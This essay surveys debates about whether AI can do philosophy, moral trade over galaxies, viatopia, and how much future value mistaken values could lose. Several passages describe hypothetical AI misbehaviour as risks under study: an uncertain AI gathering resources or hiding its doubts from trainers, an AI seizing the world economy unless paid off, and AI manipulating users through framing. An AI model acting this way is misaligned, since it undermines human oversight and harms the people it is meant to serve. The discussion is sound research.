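Armstrong concluded that an AI which learns human values would have to do moral philosophy exactly as a human would, and do it well, although nobody can define what this means. Dai agreed in the comments and complained that few researchers outside a small circle acknowledged the problem.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that metaphilosophy and what he called AI control are separate problems. He argued that if people can keep an AI system under control, they can go on thinking about philosophical questions after they build it. Others had argued that humanity must resolve a wide range of these questions first, because building AI would force it to lock in the answers. Christiano accepted that people might make harmful mistakes in the meantime, for example about how much risk of extinction to accept in order to move faster. But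 he tentatively thought the total harm would be modest over the next "subjective century", which presumably means a century's worth of thought and change, however few years it takes.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, suggested that the delay could work by giving an AI the aim of doing whatever an uploaded human would recommend after thinking for a very long time. The designers would not need to know what the upload would conclude, so most of the philosophy could happen later.

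Christiano's distinction is useful for researchers, because they can work on keeping an AI system under control without having a view on population ethics. It is less comforting for everyone else, because a perfectly controlled system does what its controllers want, and they may want to leave other people out. Christiano did not deny this, and he asked whether one could treat technology outpacing philosophy as "its own problem". Dai answered that he did not want to dampen Christiano's enthusiasm, but worried that policymakers would get the wrong impression if researchers mentioned only the part of the problem they were working on.

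*Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* raises a difficulty for proposals like Nesov's. An AI that solves philosophical problems by a process nobody understands may need superhuman power before it can solve them. For example, a machine that can predict a thousand years of someone's thoughts could probably also take over a government. Nobody could test such an AI safely, and it might cause a disaster before it becomes competent at philosophy. The post considers it more promising to understand philosophical reasoning first and then build an AI that uses it. It notes that few people have tried this, so there is no strong evidence that it is beyond human ability. For the same reason, there is also little evidence that people can do it.

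### Will AI be as good at philosophy as at technology?

All these plans assume that an AI system will eventually become good at philosophy. If it becomes able to build almost anything much earlier than that, people will have to make decisions about space and digital minds before it can help them judge what is worth building.

Dai expects such a lag for two reasons. First, developers can train an AI system hard on tasks where they can check the result, such as whether a program runs or a bridge stands. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a small chance of a vast good outweighs a certain modest one. If trainers reward the arguments they find convincing, they may end up with a system that is very good at convincing them. Second, customers pay for working software, so companies will probably spend far more on technical ability than on philosophical ability, as the whole economy already does.

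Shah objected that philosophy has always been slower than technology, so the relevant question is whether AI makes the gap wider than it would otherwise have been. He doubted that it would. He argued that animals can't do philosophy and humans are "just barely" capable of it, so there may be more room for improvement in philosophy than in engineering. Many experiments are slow and produce little data, while a great deal of philosophy is already on the internet. Shah also expected developers to produce AI in a way that resembled human development, which would give it a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. He described his intuitions as extremely fragile and probably wrong.

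The gap between technology and philosophy can be measured as a difference or as a ratio. Suppose technology advances ten steps a year and philosophy advances one. If AI makes both ten times faster, the difference grows by 90 steps a year instead of nine, but the ratio stays at ten to one. When people are able to settle other galaxies, their philosophers will know as much as they would have known at that point without AI. By the ratio, AI makes things worse only if it speeds up technology more than philosophy. The difference still matters for voters and judges, who need time to absorb what the philosophers have found.

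Dai conceded that AI systems might acquire philosophical ability in the same mysterious way that humans did. But he thought it risky to count on this, and asked how anyone would know whether a system that seemed helpful was leading people towards the truth or away from it. Shah agreed that this was a strong argument.

The dispute depends partly on what philosophy is. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that it is a science, and that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. If he is right, methods that automate mathematics may well automate philosophy too. But mistakes about value can be harder to detect than mistakes in mathematics. An AI system that believed two and two make five would soon fail at something its owners cared about, while one that believed chickens don't matter could run the world's farms profitably for centuries without revealing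 its mistake.

### What the tests show so far

AI has improved quickly on technical subjects. In early 2023, the best models did little better than guessing on a test of difficult science questions. By 2025, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they outscored people who had a doctorate in the sciences or were studying for one.

Such tests have an answer key, and mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Philosophers have nothing like Lean, so if a model produced hundreds of essays on ethics, people would have to read them and argue about them.

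There is some direct evidence that training on checkable answers helps less on tasks without them. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, human raters clearly preferred it to the older GPT-4o for mathematics and programming, but not for personal writing. This fits Dai's explanation, although personal writing differs from philosophical argument.

The evidence from studies of moral reasoning is less clear. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the New York Times column The Ethicist. Americans rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure what readers thought of the advice, so a fluent adviser with bad judgement might also score well.

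Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a weakness that such ratings could miss. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, they gave language models and people the same dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. A man who asks whether he should report his brother to the police may hear "no", and hear "no" again when he asks whether he should keep quiet. Philosophers are also prone to such effects, as the trolley questions showed, but these models were more prone to them than ordinary people.

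*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) bears most directly on the dispute between Dai and Shah. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria that experts considered essential for reasoning about them well, such as noticing who might be harmed. A model's scores on mathematics, programming and science tests did not predict its score on *MoReBench*, which suggests that moral reasoning doesn't simply improve along with technical skill. But a model can mention every consideration on the experts' list and still reach the wrong conclusion, and the experts may have left something out.

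These studies provide very little evidence. None of them tested whether an AI system could make progress on an open philosophical question, and all of them used models that companies have since replaced. There is even less evidence about the models of 2026. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), places current models somewhere below doctoral students in philosophy and above most undergraduates, but this is one person's impression.

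A competition may soon provide some evidence of how good AI is at philosophy. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, who consider AI exceptionally capable in mathematics and programming, have invited people to submit original philosophical essays written mainly by AI, along with a report on how they produced them. The deadline is 31 October 2026, and the judges, who include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, will announce the results at the end of January. First prize is $3,000, and a separate pool of $5,000 rewards creative methods. The winning essays should show roughly how good AI philosophy can be when a person chooses the best of many attempts, but not how often a model produces nonsense or whether it has found a truth that the judges would reject.

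AI has become much better at answering science questions since 2023, but nobody has properly measured how much better it has become at philosophy.

### Reasons for optimism, and two plans

Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. The estimate does not cover when this would happen. He thinks even systems that fell short would probably come closer to the right answers than humans do.

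His main argument is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, and philosophical ability did not help with that. But selection produced general intelligence, which turned out to be useful for philosophy. Developers can aim at philosophical ability much more directly, so they should be able to do better. He adds that a world with superintelligence will have an enormous amount of intellectual labour available for inventing new ways to produce this ability, although he grants that finding one might already require having it.

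The analogy works only if humans are reasonably good at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog believes they are, and gives the example that we know average utilitarianism is false. But philosophers' opinions changed little between 2009 and 2020, which may make others less confident.

Another worry is that a machine that has never felt pain might not understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AI systems can learn this from human writing, and that current models already agree that pointless agony is bad. If that isn't enough, he suggests building conscious AI systems to do the moral reflection. But then people would be creating beings with interests to find out how to treat them.

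He describes a plan he calls an escalating ladder. Philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and developers use the grades to build better systems. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Most philosophy students can see that Derek Parfit was very good, though hardly any could have written his books.

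In a discussion published by Forethought, Fin Moorhouse is sceptical that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. One reason for doubt is that mistakes could accumulate. If each round has a 5 per cent chance of rewarding a subtle error that all later graders inherit, the chance of completing twenty rounds without such an error is about 36 per cent.

Checking an argument may also be harder than it looks. In chess, confirming that a move is the best one is about as hard as finding it, because you have to consider every reply. Similarly, a philosophical argument succeeds only if it survives the best objection, which must itself be tested against the best answer. A grader who misses a decisive objection will therefore rate a bad argument too highly.

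Graders may also punish conclusions that seem weird to them, which could leave everyone with mediocre values permanently. A panel of respected moralists in 1700 might well have marked down a machine for condemning slavery. Bentham's Bulldog wants graders to stay as neutral as they can, but he also lets them treat a sufficiently wrong answer as a sign of bad reasoning. The moralists would have thought this exception applied to the machine's condemnation of slavery.

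Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about a plan he credits to Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligences to follow different rules of reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. They would test all the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then put the philosophical questions to whichever did best.

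This avoids asking humans to grade philosophy that is beyond them. But habits of reasoning that help in physics may mislead in ethics. A preference for simple theories helped physicists explain how the planets move, and in ethics it might lead a machine to conclude that only pleasure matters. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right rules may differ between fields, and that a good reasoner with bad moral intuitions may never find the right view. He suggests combining several of the best systems and trusting them where they agree. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if they all learned from the same human writing, because they might share its mistakes.

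### Ability and willingness

An AI system that can do philosophy well might still not do it when it matters. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, considers this the larger problem in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He expects sufficiently advanced AI to become capable of good philosophy by default, because a system that is better than humans at everything will also be better at philosophy. Such a system would be able to predict how people would extend their idea of honesty to an unfamiliar case, but it might not care and might act on a different idea.

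Carlsmith speaks of "human-like" philosophy because he doubts that every question has an objectively correct answer. People deciding whether they may use pigs in medical experiments, for example, might be able to extend their existing moral ideas in several consistent ways, and still care a great deal about extending them in their own way. Teaching an AI system to do this may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching it mathematics. Carlsmith acknowledges that different people might endorse different ways of reasoning even after long reflection. He compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should learn with the question of whom it should obey, but doesn't try to settle either, so Baum's problem of membership remains.

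He also thinks some writers exaggerate how much philosophy people need now. An AI system doesn't need a subtle moral theory to know that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. People constantly make philosophical mistakes, and most do no permanent damage. He therefore recommends building AI systems that don't turn against humans, then using them to work on the harder questions. He argues that people need to handle the next few steps well but don't need to know everything that comes after them.

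Manipulation is the exception that troubles him most. Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether her country should give digital minds the vote. The system can predict that she will say yes if it begins with their suffering and no if it begins with their numbers. Asking her which order is fairer doesn't solve the problem, because the system can also predict how she will respond to each wording of that question. In other cases, the situation might be too complicated for the person to understand, or there might be no time to ask. So the system has to decide for itself what counts as manipulation, and philosophers have not worked this out well even for ordinary emotional rhetoric.

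People can't put off questions of value until AI systems have answered them, because they would be relying on those systems while they waited. If the systems were subtly steering them, people might approve each answer without noticing the influence.

Carlsmith thinks researchers can start on this now. They could collect examples of people reasoning well about real and unfamiliar dilemmas and train models on them. He considers such examples more useful than academic papers. Researchers could also let models reflect on their own principles in a secure setting and observe which principles they end up with. If a model that began by valuing honesty regularly reasoned its way into deceiving people, it would be good to find out before giving it any power.

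### Can a philosophically competent AI stay obedient?

Dai sees a deeper conflict between obedience and good philosophy. Nobody has settled what values are or whether there are moral truths, so a philosophically competent AI system would be uncertain about both. It then couldn't be sure that it ought to serve humans. If there are moral truths, perhaps it should follow them even when its owners don't. Or perhaps each being's real values are the ones it would hold after long reflection, and the system's might differ from ours.

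A sensible person who is very unsure about morality might try to avoid terrible mistakes, save money and keep her options open until she knows more. An AI system that reasoned the same way would gather resources of its own, which is roughly what people fear from a misaligned one.

Training the system to obey might stop this but might also damage its reasoning. The system could come to believe firmly that there are no moral truths, because that belief makes obedience easiest to justify. It could remain open-minded about everything except its own aims. Or it could keep its doubts and learn to hide them. Dai described this conflict soon after noticing it, and he wasn't sure how much weight to give it.

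The reader who doubted that AI systems must work like natural agents suggested dividing the work. One system would study philosophy without seeing itself as acting in the world. Another would use the results to plan on behalf of particular people or institutions, and simpler tools would carry out instructions. The reader did not know whether the conflict would return in another form.

The division might well keep the philosopher harmless, but it also limits the philosopher to giving advice. Suppose the philosopher concludes, correctly, that a company's digital workers suffer and that the company should free them. The planning system, which belongs to the company's directors, can explain the argument to them as clearly as they like, but if they would rather keep the workers, it will help them do that.

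## Could a compromise serve many goals without settling which are right?

If people who care about those digital workers own something the directors would rather have, they might be able to trade it for the workers' freedom without persuading the directors of anything. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such a bargain moral trade, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research on Moral Trade* (2015) describes it as an arrangement that every side regards as an improvement.

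*Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought paper by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives an everyday example. Annie litters, which bothers Bob, and Bob doesn't recycle, which bothers Annie. If she stops littering in exchange for him recycling, both think the world has improved, even if they still disagree about which habit was worse. If people could decide the future of the galaxies in the same way, they would have to agree on who gets what, but not on what is good.

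### Two groups and many galaxies

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the smaller group could have every other galaxy within reach.

A hypothetical example shows why two groups with different goals might both accept a compromise. Suppose the homebodies and the settlers each rate owning everything at 100 points. The homebodies assign 90 points to the Milky Way and 10 to all the other galaxies, while the settlers do the reverse. If they fight over everything with equal chances of winning, each side can expect 0.5 × 100 = 50 points, minus whatever the war destroys. Splitting both the Milky Way and the other galaxies in half also gives each side 50. But if the homebodies take the Milky Way and the settlers take the rest, each side gets 90.

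Both sides can gain from a deal even when one is much stronger. Suppose the settlers would win a war 95 times out of 100. They can expect 95 points from fighting, so an offer worth 90 is not enough. The homebodies can expect only 5 points from a war, so they have reason to add 60 per cent of the Milky Way to their offer. This gives the settlers 90 + 6 = 96 points and leaves the homebodies with 0.4 × 90 = 36. The weaker side does far better than in a war, but its share depends on its strength, and it would not get more for being right about morality.

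Groups can also gain from differences in patience and in willingness to take risks. Some people want help for those alive today, while others don't mind waiting. Some would take a chance on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled, while others would rather have a safe one nearby. Sometimes groups don't have to divide anything, because one outcome can satisfy them all. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

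*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) credits Eric Drexler with a related idea called Paretopia. Drexler argues that AI could make everyone so rich that most people should care much more about whether this wealth appears than about getting a larger share of it. Someone who would be happy with one planet gains little from a thousand, and would be foolish to risk a war for them.

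All such deals depend on both sides keeping their promises. Once the settlers own billions of galaxies, they could come back and take the Milky Way. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible. They also expect it to make bargaining easy, because each group could have an enormous number of AI delegates looking for deals. If they are wrong about the contracts, the homebodies would have to trust the settlers to keep their promise.

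### Does more wisdom help every side?

People also need time and understanding to find these deals. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik argued that a slower, more clear-headed world improves the prospects of almost every set of values. War and arms races waste resources that all sides could have used, and a hurried team is less likely to guard against scientific simulations that contain suffering minds. He therefore has a reason to want everyone to become wiser, including people who don't share his priority of reducing suffering.

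The claim assumes that each group's share of power is fixed. For example, if a tenth of voters agree with you and everyone becomes better informed, your side still has a tenth of the votes, and every voter knows better how to get what they want.

Tomasik gives two exceptions. In the first, the Earth contains only two Stone Age tribes. One thinks the land is beautiful as it is, and the other wants to develop it. As long as neither knows how to build much, the land stays wild without any effort from the first tribe. If both tribes become wiser, the second can build roads and drain marshes, so the land is less safe than before, even if the first tribe gains more of the new wisdom. Because the tribes' goals conflict, giving both more resources can leave one worse off.

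He thinks this example is somewhat misleading, because wisdom also helps the tribes avoid a war. They could agree to modest development with protected areas, which would leave the nature lovers better off than fighting and losing. But this reply assumes the tribes already have the new abilities. The nature lovers were better off still when nobody could drain a marsh, and no treaty that allows development would restore what they had.

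His other exception concerns disaster shelters, which would let a few people survive a global catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Many altruists support them because they want humanity to settle space. People who give priority to reducing suffering probably oppose them, since shelters make space settlement more likely without making the settlers any more humane. Suppose the amount of work on shelters is proportional to the number of supporters minus the number of opponents. With 10 supporters and 1 opponent, the difference is 9. If better education then leads a hundred times as many people on each side to take an interest, the difference becomes 1,000 − 100 = 900. The opponents' share of the total hasn't changed, but the world now puts a hundred times as much work into something they think harmful.

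Multiplying both sides by a hundred would not have changed the result of an election, which depends only on proportions. The outcome for shelters depends on the difference between the two numbers, which would also grow a hundredfold. Wisdom can therefore hurt any group that has been safe mainly because its opponents were too ignorant or too few to act.

Tomasik hopes there aren't many such cases. But the size of the exceptions matters more than their number, and space settlement may be the largest thing people ever do. For someone who expects it to multiply suffering, this one exception could outweigh all the ordinary benefits of a wiser world. A bargain might still help. For example, supporters of shelters could promise strict protections against suffering in space if opponents agreed to stop opposing the shelters. But with only 100 opponents against 1,000 supporters, the opponents would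 have little to offer.

### Leaving people free to agree

In *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann (2024) introduces an updated version of a book she wrote with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson. They describe civilisation as a game whose players want different things, and they expect some future players to be artificial minds with goals that humans may find very alien. Nobody knows enough about all these goals to plan for them, so the book recommends voluntary cooperation, in which each player is free to accept or refuse any deal.

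People usually consent only to what they expect to benefit them, so a voluntary deal tends to make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Duettmann calls such a change "Pareto-preferred", after a standard idea in economics. Over thousands of years, people developed prices, property and contracts, which made more of these deals possible. She points out that violence fell and health and education improved over the same period.

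The book also discusses new tools that would let people make deals they can't make now. The overview chapter of the original edition, Foresight Institute's *What to Expect From This Game*, claimed that blockchains, shared records kept by many computers at once, make institutions incorruptible. It also claimed that smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, democratise the right to make contracts. The 2024 version drops the first claim and says only that smart contracts "might" do the second. Both versions acknowledge that helping seven billion people find one another, bargain and enforce the result would be extraordinarily difficult.

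Voluntary cooperation needs protection from anyone strong enough to ignore it. Duettmann distrusts a central authority with a monopoly on violence, because nobody could check it. She would rather have many parties watch one another, using secure software and tamper-evident recorders inside automated systems. The idea is attractive, but she concedes that such systems are hard to envision. She also accepts that a winner-takes-all race to expand first could decide the future instead. The losers of that race might see what was happening through monitoring, but this would be of little use if they couldn't stop it.

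Voluntary deals can also harm people who never agreed to them. Two companies may sign a contract to build a dangerous AI system together, while everyone else bears part of the risk. The results also depend on what people own when the bargaining starts. In the comments on MacAskill's post, a reader called Simon suggested relying on markets, with laws against monopoly and taxes on harm to third parties. Ord replied that economic theory shows that such markets reach a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but not that they maximise welfare. A world with one very happy person and eight billion miserable ones can be at such a point. Simon agreed that redistribution was important and thought that existing political institutions might be able to provide it.

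People who choose separately can miss deals that all of them would welcome. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, which MacAskill wrote with Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor in 2026, uses the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill it with simulations of himself or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Suppose each owner values a galaxy of his simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy people. If he decides alone, he will choose the simulations. But if all million owners agree to choose happy people, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of happy people, which he values a thousand times as much as what he gave up. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively conclude that power should be spread fairly widely, so that there is more to gain from such agreements, and that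 people should get better at coordinating.

### What trade needs in order to work

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if good futures are rare, trade is the most likely route to a very good future. They argue that this could work even if only a minority comes to hold the right values, perhaps as few as one person in a million, provided that these people want to spend most of what they own on doing good and can bargain with everyone else.

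Bargaining works badly among people whose wants have no limit. Suppose the homebodies in the galaxy example are replaced by a second group of settlers, who also want every galaxy but would fill them with something else. Each group values half the galaxies at 50 points, the same as an even chance of winning them all. A deal spares both groups a war, but neither can trade something it hardly wants for something it wants a great deal. For the same reason, two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, even though the two groups' values look more alike.

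MacAskill gave a financial version in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in February 2026. Suppose an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of seizing a world economy worth about a quadrillion dollars, and values twice as much money exactly twice as highly. People would have to offer it $500 trillion to give up the attempt. Nearly any human would settle for far less, since the first few million dollars change a life more than the next few trillion. MacAskill therefore proposes training AI systems to be averse to risk, so that they too would prefer a modest but certain payment.

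Few people today have unlimited wants, and many who do are altruists who want to help as many beings as possible, but great wealth may also bring out unlimited selfish wants. Forethought's essay gives a rough guess that if one person in a thousand has such altruistic wants, about one in a hundred people with nearly unlimited wants will be an altruist of this kind. If everyone in that group starts equally rich and gains little from trade, the altruists will end up with about a hundredth of the group's wealth.

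Power also has to be spread widely enough for someone with good values to have a share of it. If one person in 10,000 holds the right view, a million decision-makers chosen at random would include about a hundred who do, but a group of 300 would have only a 3 per cent chance of including even one. Real rulers are probably worse than a random draw. MacAskill told Wiblin that past authoritarian leaders include Stalin, Hitler and Mao, and that people with total power are less likely to reflect well because they no longer have to deal with equals.

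Voting can also prevent good trades. If 51 per cent of voters are homebodies, they could ban settlement outside the Milky Way. In the example, the ban would take 90 points from the settlers to protect something worth at most 10 points to the homebodies.

Timing also matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many people could get most of what they want with fairly few resources if the bargaining happened now, but may have unlimited wants once they are very rich. Other deals have to be made while the outcome is still uncertain, like the rivals' promise to share whatever the winner of the race gains. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* compares such deals to insurance. Suppose Ana wants planets mainly to protect digital minds, and needs them only if such minds can feel. Ben wants planets in either case. If the odds are even and nobody knows the answer yet,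 Ana could promise Ben ten planets if digital minds can't feel, in return for eight of his if they can. Ben gains one planet on average, and Ana gets extra planets in the only case where she needs them.

But an early deal binds people before they have had much time to think. A treaty that divided the galaxies in 2030 might not mention digital minds.

### Those with nothing to offer

The homebodies and the settlers each get 90 points from their treaty, whatever happens to the animals on the homebodies' planets or the minds the settlers will create. Animals, future people and minds not yet created can't refuse to sign, so they get only what others choose to give them.

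A compromise could still achieve a lot. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a minority who care about digital minds could bargain on their behalf if better treatment is cheap. For example, if decent conditions for a company's digital workers cost its owner $1 million a year and the minority will pay $2 million, both gain from an agreement. But the workers' treatment then depends on the minority's wealth. If decent conditions cost $3 million, the workers get nothing, although their suffering is just as bad.

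Payment can also make things worse. Once the owner knows that people will pay to relieve suffering, he can build a second site full of miserable workers in order to sell their relief.

### When trade turns into extortion

That owner is close to making a threat. Forethought's essay describes a plainer case, in which Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her part of what he owns. If he agrees, she will spend it on things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she keeps her word, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob thinks the world would have been better without her. Unbreakable contracts would make honest deals safer, but Alice could also use one to bind herself to carry out her threat.

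Carrying out even a few threats could ruin a future. Suppose one unit of resources spent on torment does as much harm as a hundred units of ordinary spending do good. If people use just 1 per cent of all resources to carry out such threats and the rest for ordinary spending, the harm slightly outweighs the good.

How much threats matter depends on which view of value is correct. On some views, value has a ceiling, so a thousand galaxies of happy people may be hardly better than one. On others, each extra galaxy adds as much as the one before. Views also differ on how much weight bad things get, and on whether good and bad go into one total or have separate limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether trade would lead to a mostly great future on each kind of view, first if people spend a small but meaningful share of resources on carrying out threats, and then if somebody finds a way to prevent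 this.

| If the correct view says that value | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| has a ceiling, with one total, and bads aren't especially heavy | Likely | Likely |
| has a ceiling, with one total, and bads are heavy | Unlikely | Likely |
| has a ceiling, with goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| has no ceiling, and bads aren't especially heavy | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other views are compatible with it | Unlikely |
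| has no ceiling, and bads are heavy | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Separate limits on the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things are a problem because a huge future would probably reach both. If good things can add at most 100 points in total and bad things can subtract 100 or more, a universe with plenty of both ends up at zero or below.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if this requires some sacrifice. They also conclude that people should give a small share of resources to every view that is easy to satisfy, since this could bring about a future that is nearly ideal by the standards of many views. The second recommendation is easier to follow, because nobody has worked out how to follow the first. They say they have not studied threats in depth, and that little has been written publicly because describing threats can encourage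 people to make them. They also doubt that every side would accept, and keep to, a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

### Aiming for a good place to decide from

Trade depends so much on who holds power and how people bargain that one could try to get these conditions right first and leave the rest open. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill calls this aim a viatopia, meaning an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

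He contrasts this with designing a perfect society, which people have repeatedly got wrong, and with fixing urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together. His provisional list for a viatopia includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade. He also wants people to keep many futures possible, to be able and willing to reflect on their values, and to debate in ways that favour better arguments. In the interview with Wiblin, he compared the approach to the US Constitutional Convention, which in his view set a process for making decisions and left room for experiments.

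A footnote to MacAskill's post defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If the only other possible outcome is a future worth nothing, a society needs at least a 50 per cent chance of the best outcome to qualify.

In the comments, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. The example of the teenager's education partly answers him, because most careers reward the same basic skills. But this answer fails where goals conflict. For example, MacAskill lists technological ability among the things that would help a society whatever future it wanted, yet the Stone Age nature lovers would have wanted less of it. Mathers also noticed that the list doesn't mention concentration of power. This looks like an omission, since MacAskill told Wiblin a month later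 that he strongly favours spreading power.

Dai doubts the parts about reflection and debate. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they will also disagree about whether a debate is letting the better ones win. He thinks the vast majority of people lack both the raw mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and he expects AI to make this worse, or at least not to improve it enough. As far as he can see, solving these problems would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy that showed the right way to reflect and convinced everyone. He adds that people often adopt moral views to gain status. Hardly anyone will admit this, because admitting it would lower their status, so he suspects that no amount of philosophical progress would fix it.

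If Dai is right, MacAskill's list depends on progress on one of the hardest questions it was meant to leave for later. Dai's doubts are less of a problem for trade between groups that already know what they want. The homebodies and the settlers can divide the galaxies even if each thinks the other's philosophy is absurd. But the treaty will protect the animals on the homebodies' planets only if somebody with something to trade cares about them.

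## How much of the future's value could be lost?

If the homebodies and the settlers leave animals out of their treaty, the share of the future's value they lose depends on how much animals matter and whether a future that treats animals badly can still be good in other ways. Nobody can measure this, but a few writers have guessed how much value people might lose through such mistakes, and their guesses range from a few per cent to nearly everything.

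These percentages can be understood through the gambles that Moorhouse and MacAskill use to compare futures. On their scale, early extinction is worth 0 and the best future people could realistically reach is worth 1. A mistake that lowers the value of the best future to 0.9 is therefore as bad as adding a 10 per cent risk of early extinction.

### Christiano's guess

Christiano and Dai argued about the size of the loss in the comments on Christiano's post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*. Dai began with the mathematician and RAND consultant John von Neumann, who wanted the United States to attack Moscow before the Soviet Union could build a nuclear arsenal. If Americans would have favoured a first strike, or the threat of one, after thinking their values through, then their confusion about values may have lost them a great deal of value. Otherwise, following von Neumann's advice would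 have been the serious mistake.

Even with hindsight, it is hard to say how large the loss was. One commenter wrote that von Neumann was definitely right if the Cold War had a 90 per cent chance of ending in total nuclear war and the world got lucky, but "totally nuts" if deterrence was always going to hold. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill millions of people to prevent a possible war would disagree with von Neumann in both cases. Other commenters doubted that the United States could have won a preventive war, since it had fewer than 100 bombs in 1948 and only slow aircraft to carry them.

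Christiano agreed that people lose something by failing to sort out values early, and asked what fraction of the future's value they lose in each "subjective year". He guessed 1 to 2 per cent per doubling. He did not define "doubling" in the exchange, but his post mentions a 20-year doubling time for the broader economy, so he probably meant a doubling of the economy. On that reading, the loss depends on economic growth rather than calendar time, so if AI made the economy double every year, people would lose in one year what they would otherwise have lost in twenty.

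Christiano added a second loss in case AI speeds up the arrival of problems more than it speeds up philosophy. If AI quickly raises the value questions that would normally come up over five doublings, but philosophers make only four doublings' worth of progress in that time, people face the new questions one doubling behind. He guessed that the gap would be about this size, and that it would mean losing a further 1 to 2 per cent.

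By comparison, he put the loss from "AI risk proper" at 10 to 20 per cent. He put the risk of extinction from other technologies, in the extra years before general AI arrives, at 0.1 to 1 per cent. This is why he was not very worried about philosophy falling behind. He called his numbers "very made up" and said that just thinking more about the structure of the problem might change his view.

### What he left out

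Christiano counted only the harm people do because even the best available understanding of values is deficient. He left out the harm they do by ignoring that understanding. For example, if by 2040 the best philosophers have worked out that a company's digital workers can suffer, but the company's directors have never read their work, the workers' suffering adds nothing to Christiano's estimate.

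He agreed that such failures could be a large problem, but considered it a separate one, since people also act on bad views about ordinary facts. Dai thought the two problems belonged together because AI could let people do far more damage with mistaken philosophical views, or lock in those views before most people had a chance to correct them. He also thought a solution to metaphilosophy might address both problems if it let AI systems make progress in philosophy and convinced people to trust the results.

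The omission matters a great deal. Christiano's 1 to 2 per cent excludes the value lost when a selfish ruler ignores the philosophers' answers, or when an engineer never thinks to ask about animals, if somebody else already had the answer. One can accept his estimate in full and still think that people will lose much more of the future's value in these ways.

### Many small losses

Dai also objected that 1 per cent per doubling is a lot if it continues for tens of doublings. If each doubling removes 1 per cent of the remaining value, about 90 per cent is left after ten doublings (0.99 to the power of 10).

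| Doublings | Size of the economy | Value lost at 1% per doubling | Value lost at 2% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times today's | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | about 10% | about 18% |
| 30 | about a billion times | about 26% | about 45% |

At one doubling every 20 years, thirty doublings would take 600 years. But if 2 per cent of the future's value is lost with each doubling, the total loss after only ten doublings is almost as large as the upper end of Christiano's estimate for AI risk.

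The total depends on the rate of loss staying the same with each doubling, which neither of them argued for. If the loss starts at 2 per cent and halves with each doubling, because people learn from their mistakes, the total never goes much above 4 per cent, however long growth continues. If the questions get harder as people start to design new minds and divide up galaxies, the total could be far higher than in the table.

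Christiano accepted that AI could close the gap in philosophy, but thought the loss per doubling was still the right measure of how urgent the problem is. If a barn roof leaks and 1 per cent of the remaining grain rots each month, a farmer who never repairs it will lose nearly all his grain, but delaying the repair by a month loses him only another 1 per cent. He can therefore reasonably deal with a more urgent problem first, such as a kitchen fire.

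This reply is good as long as the farmer can still repair the roof later, but lock-in would prevent that. If people are about to make their present values permanent, the relevant number is the total loss over all later doublings, and they could lose much more than 1 or 2 per cent by waiting for one more doubling.

### Could one question cost a tenth of everything?

Dai suspected that Christiano's rate was too low. His example was the question of how people should divide what they have between saving, spending on themselves and their families, and helping others. He asked whether someone with serious doubts about morality would be wrong to estimate that current answers to this question alone lose more than 10 per cent of the value at stake.

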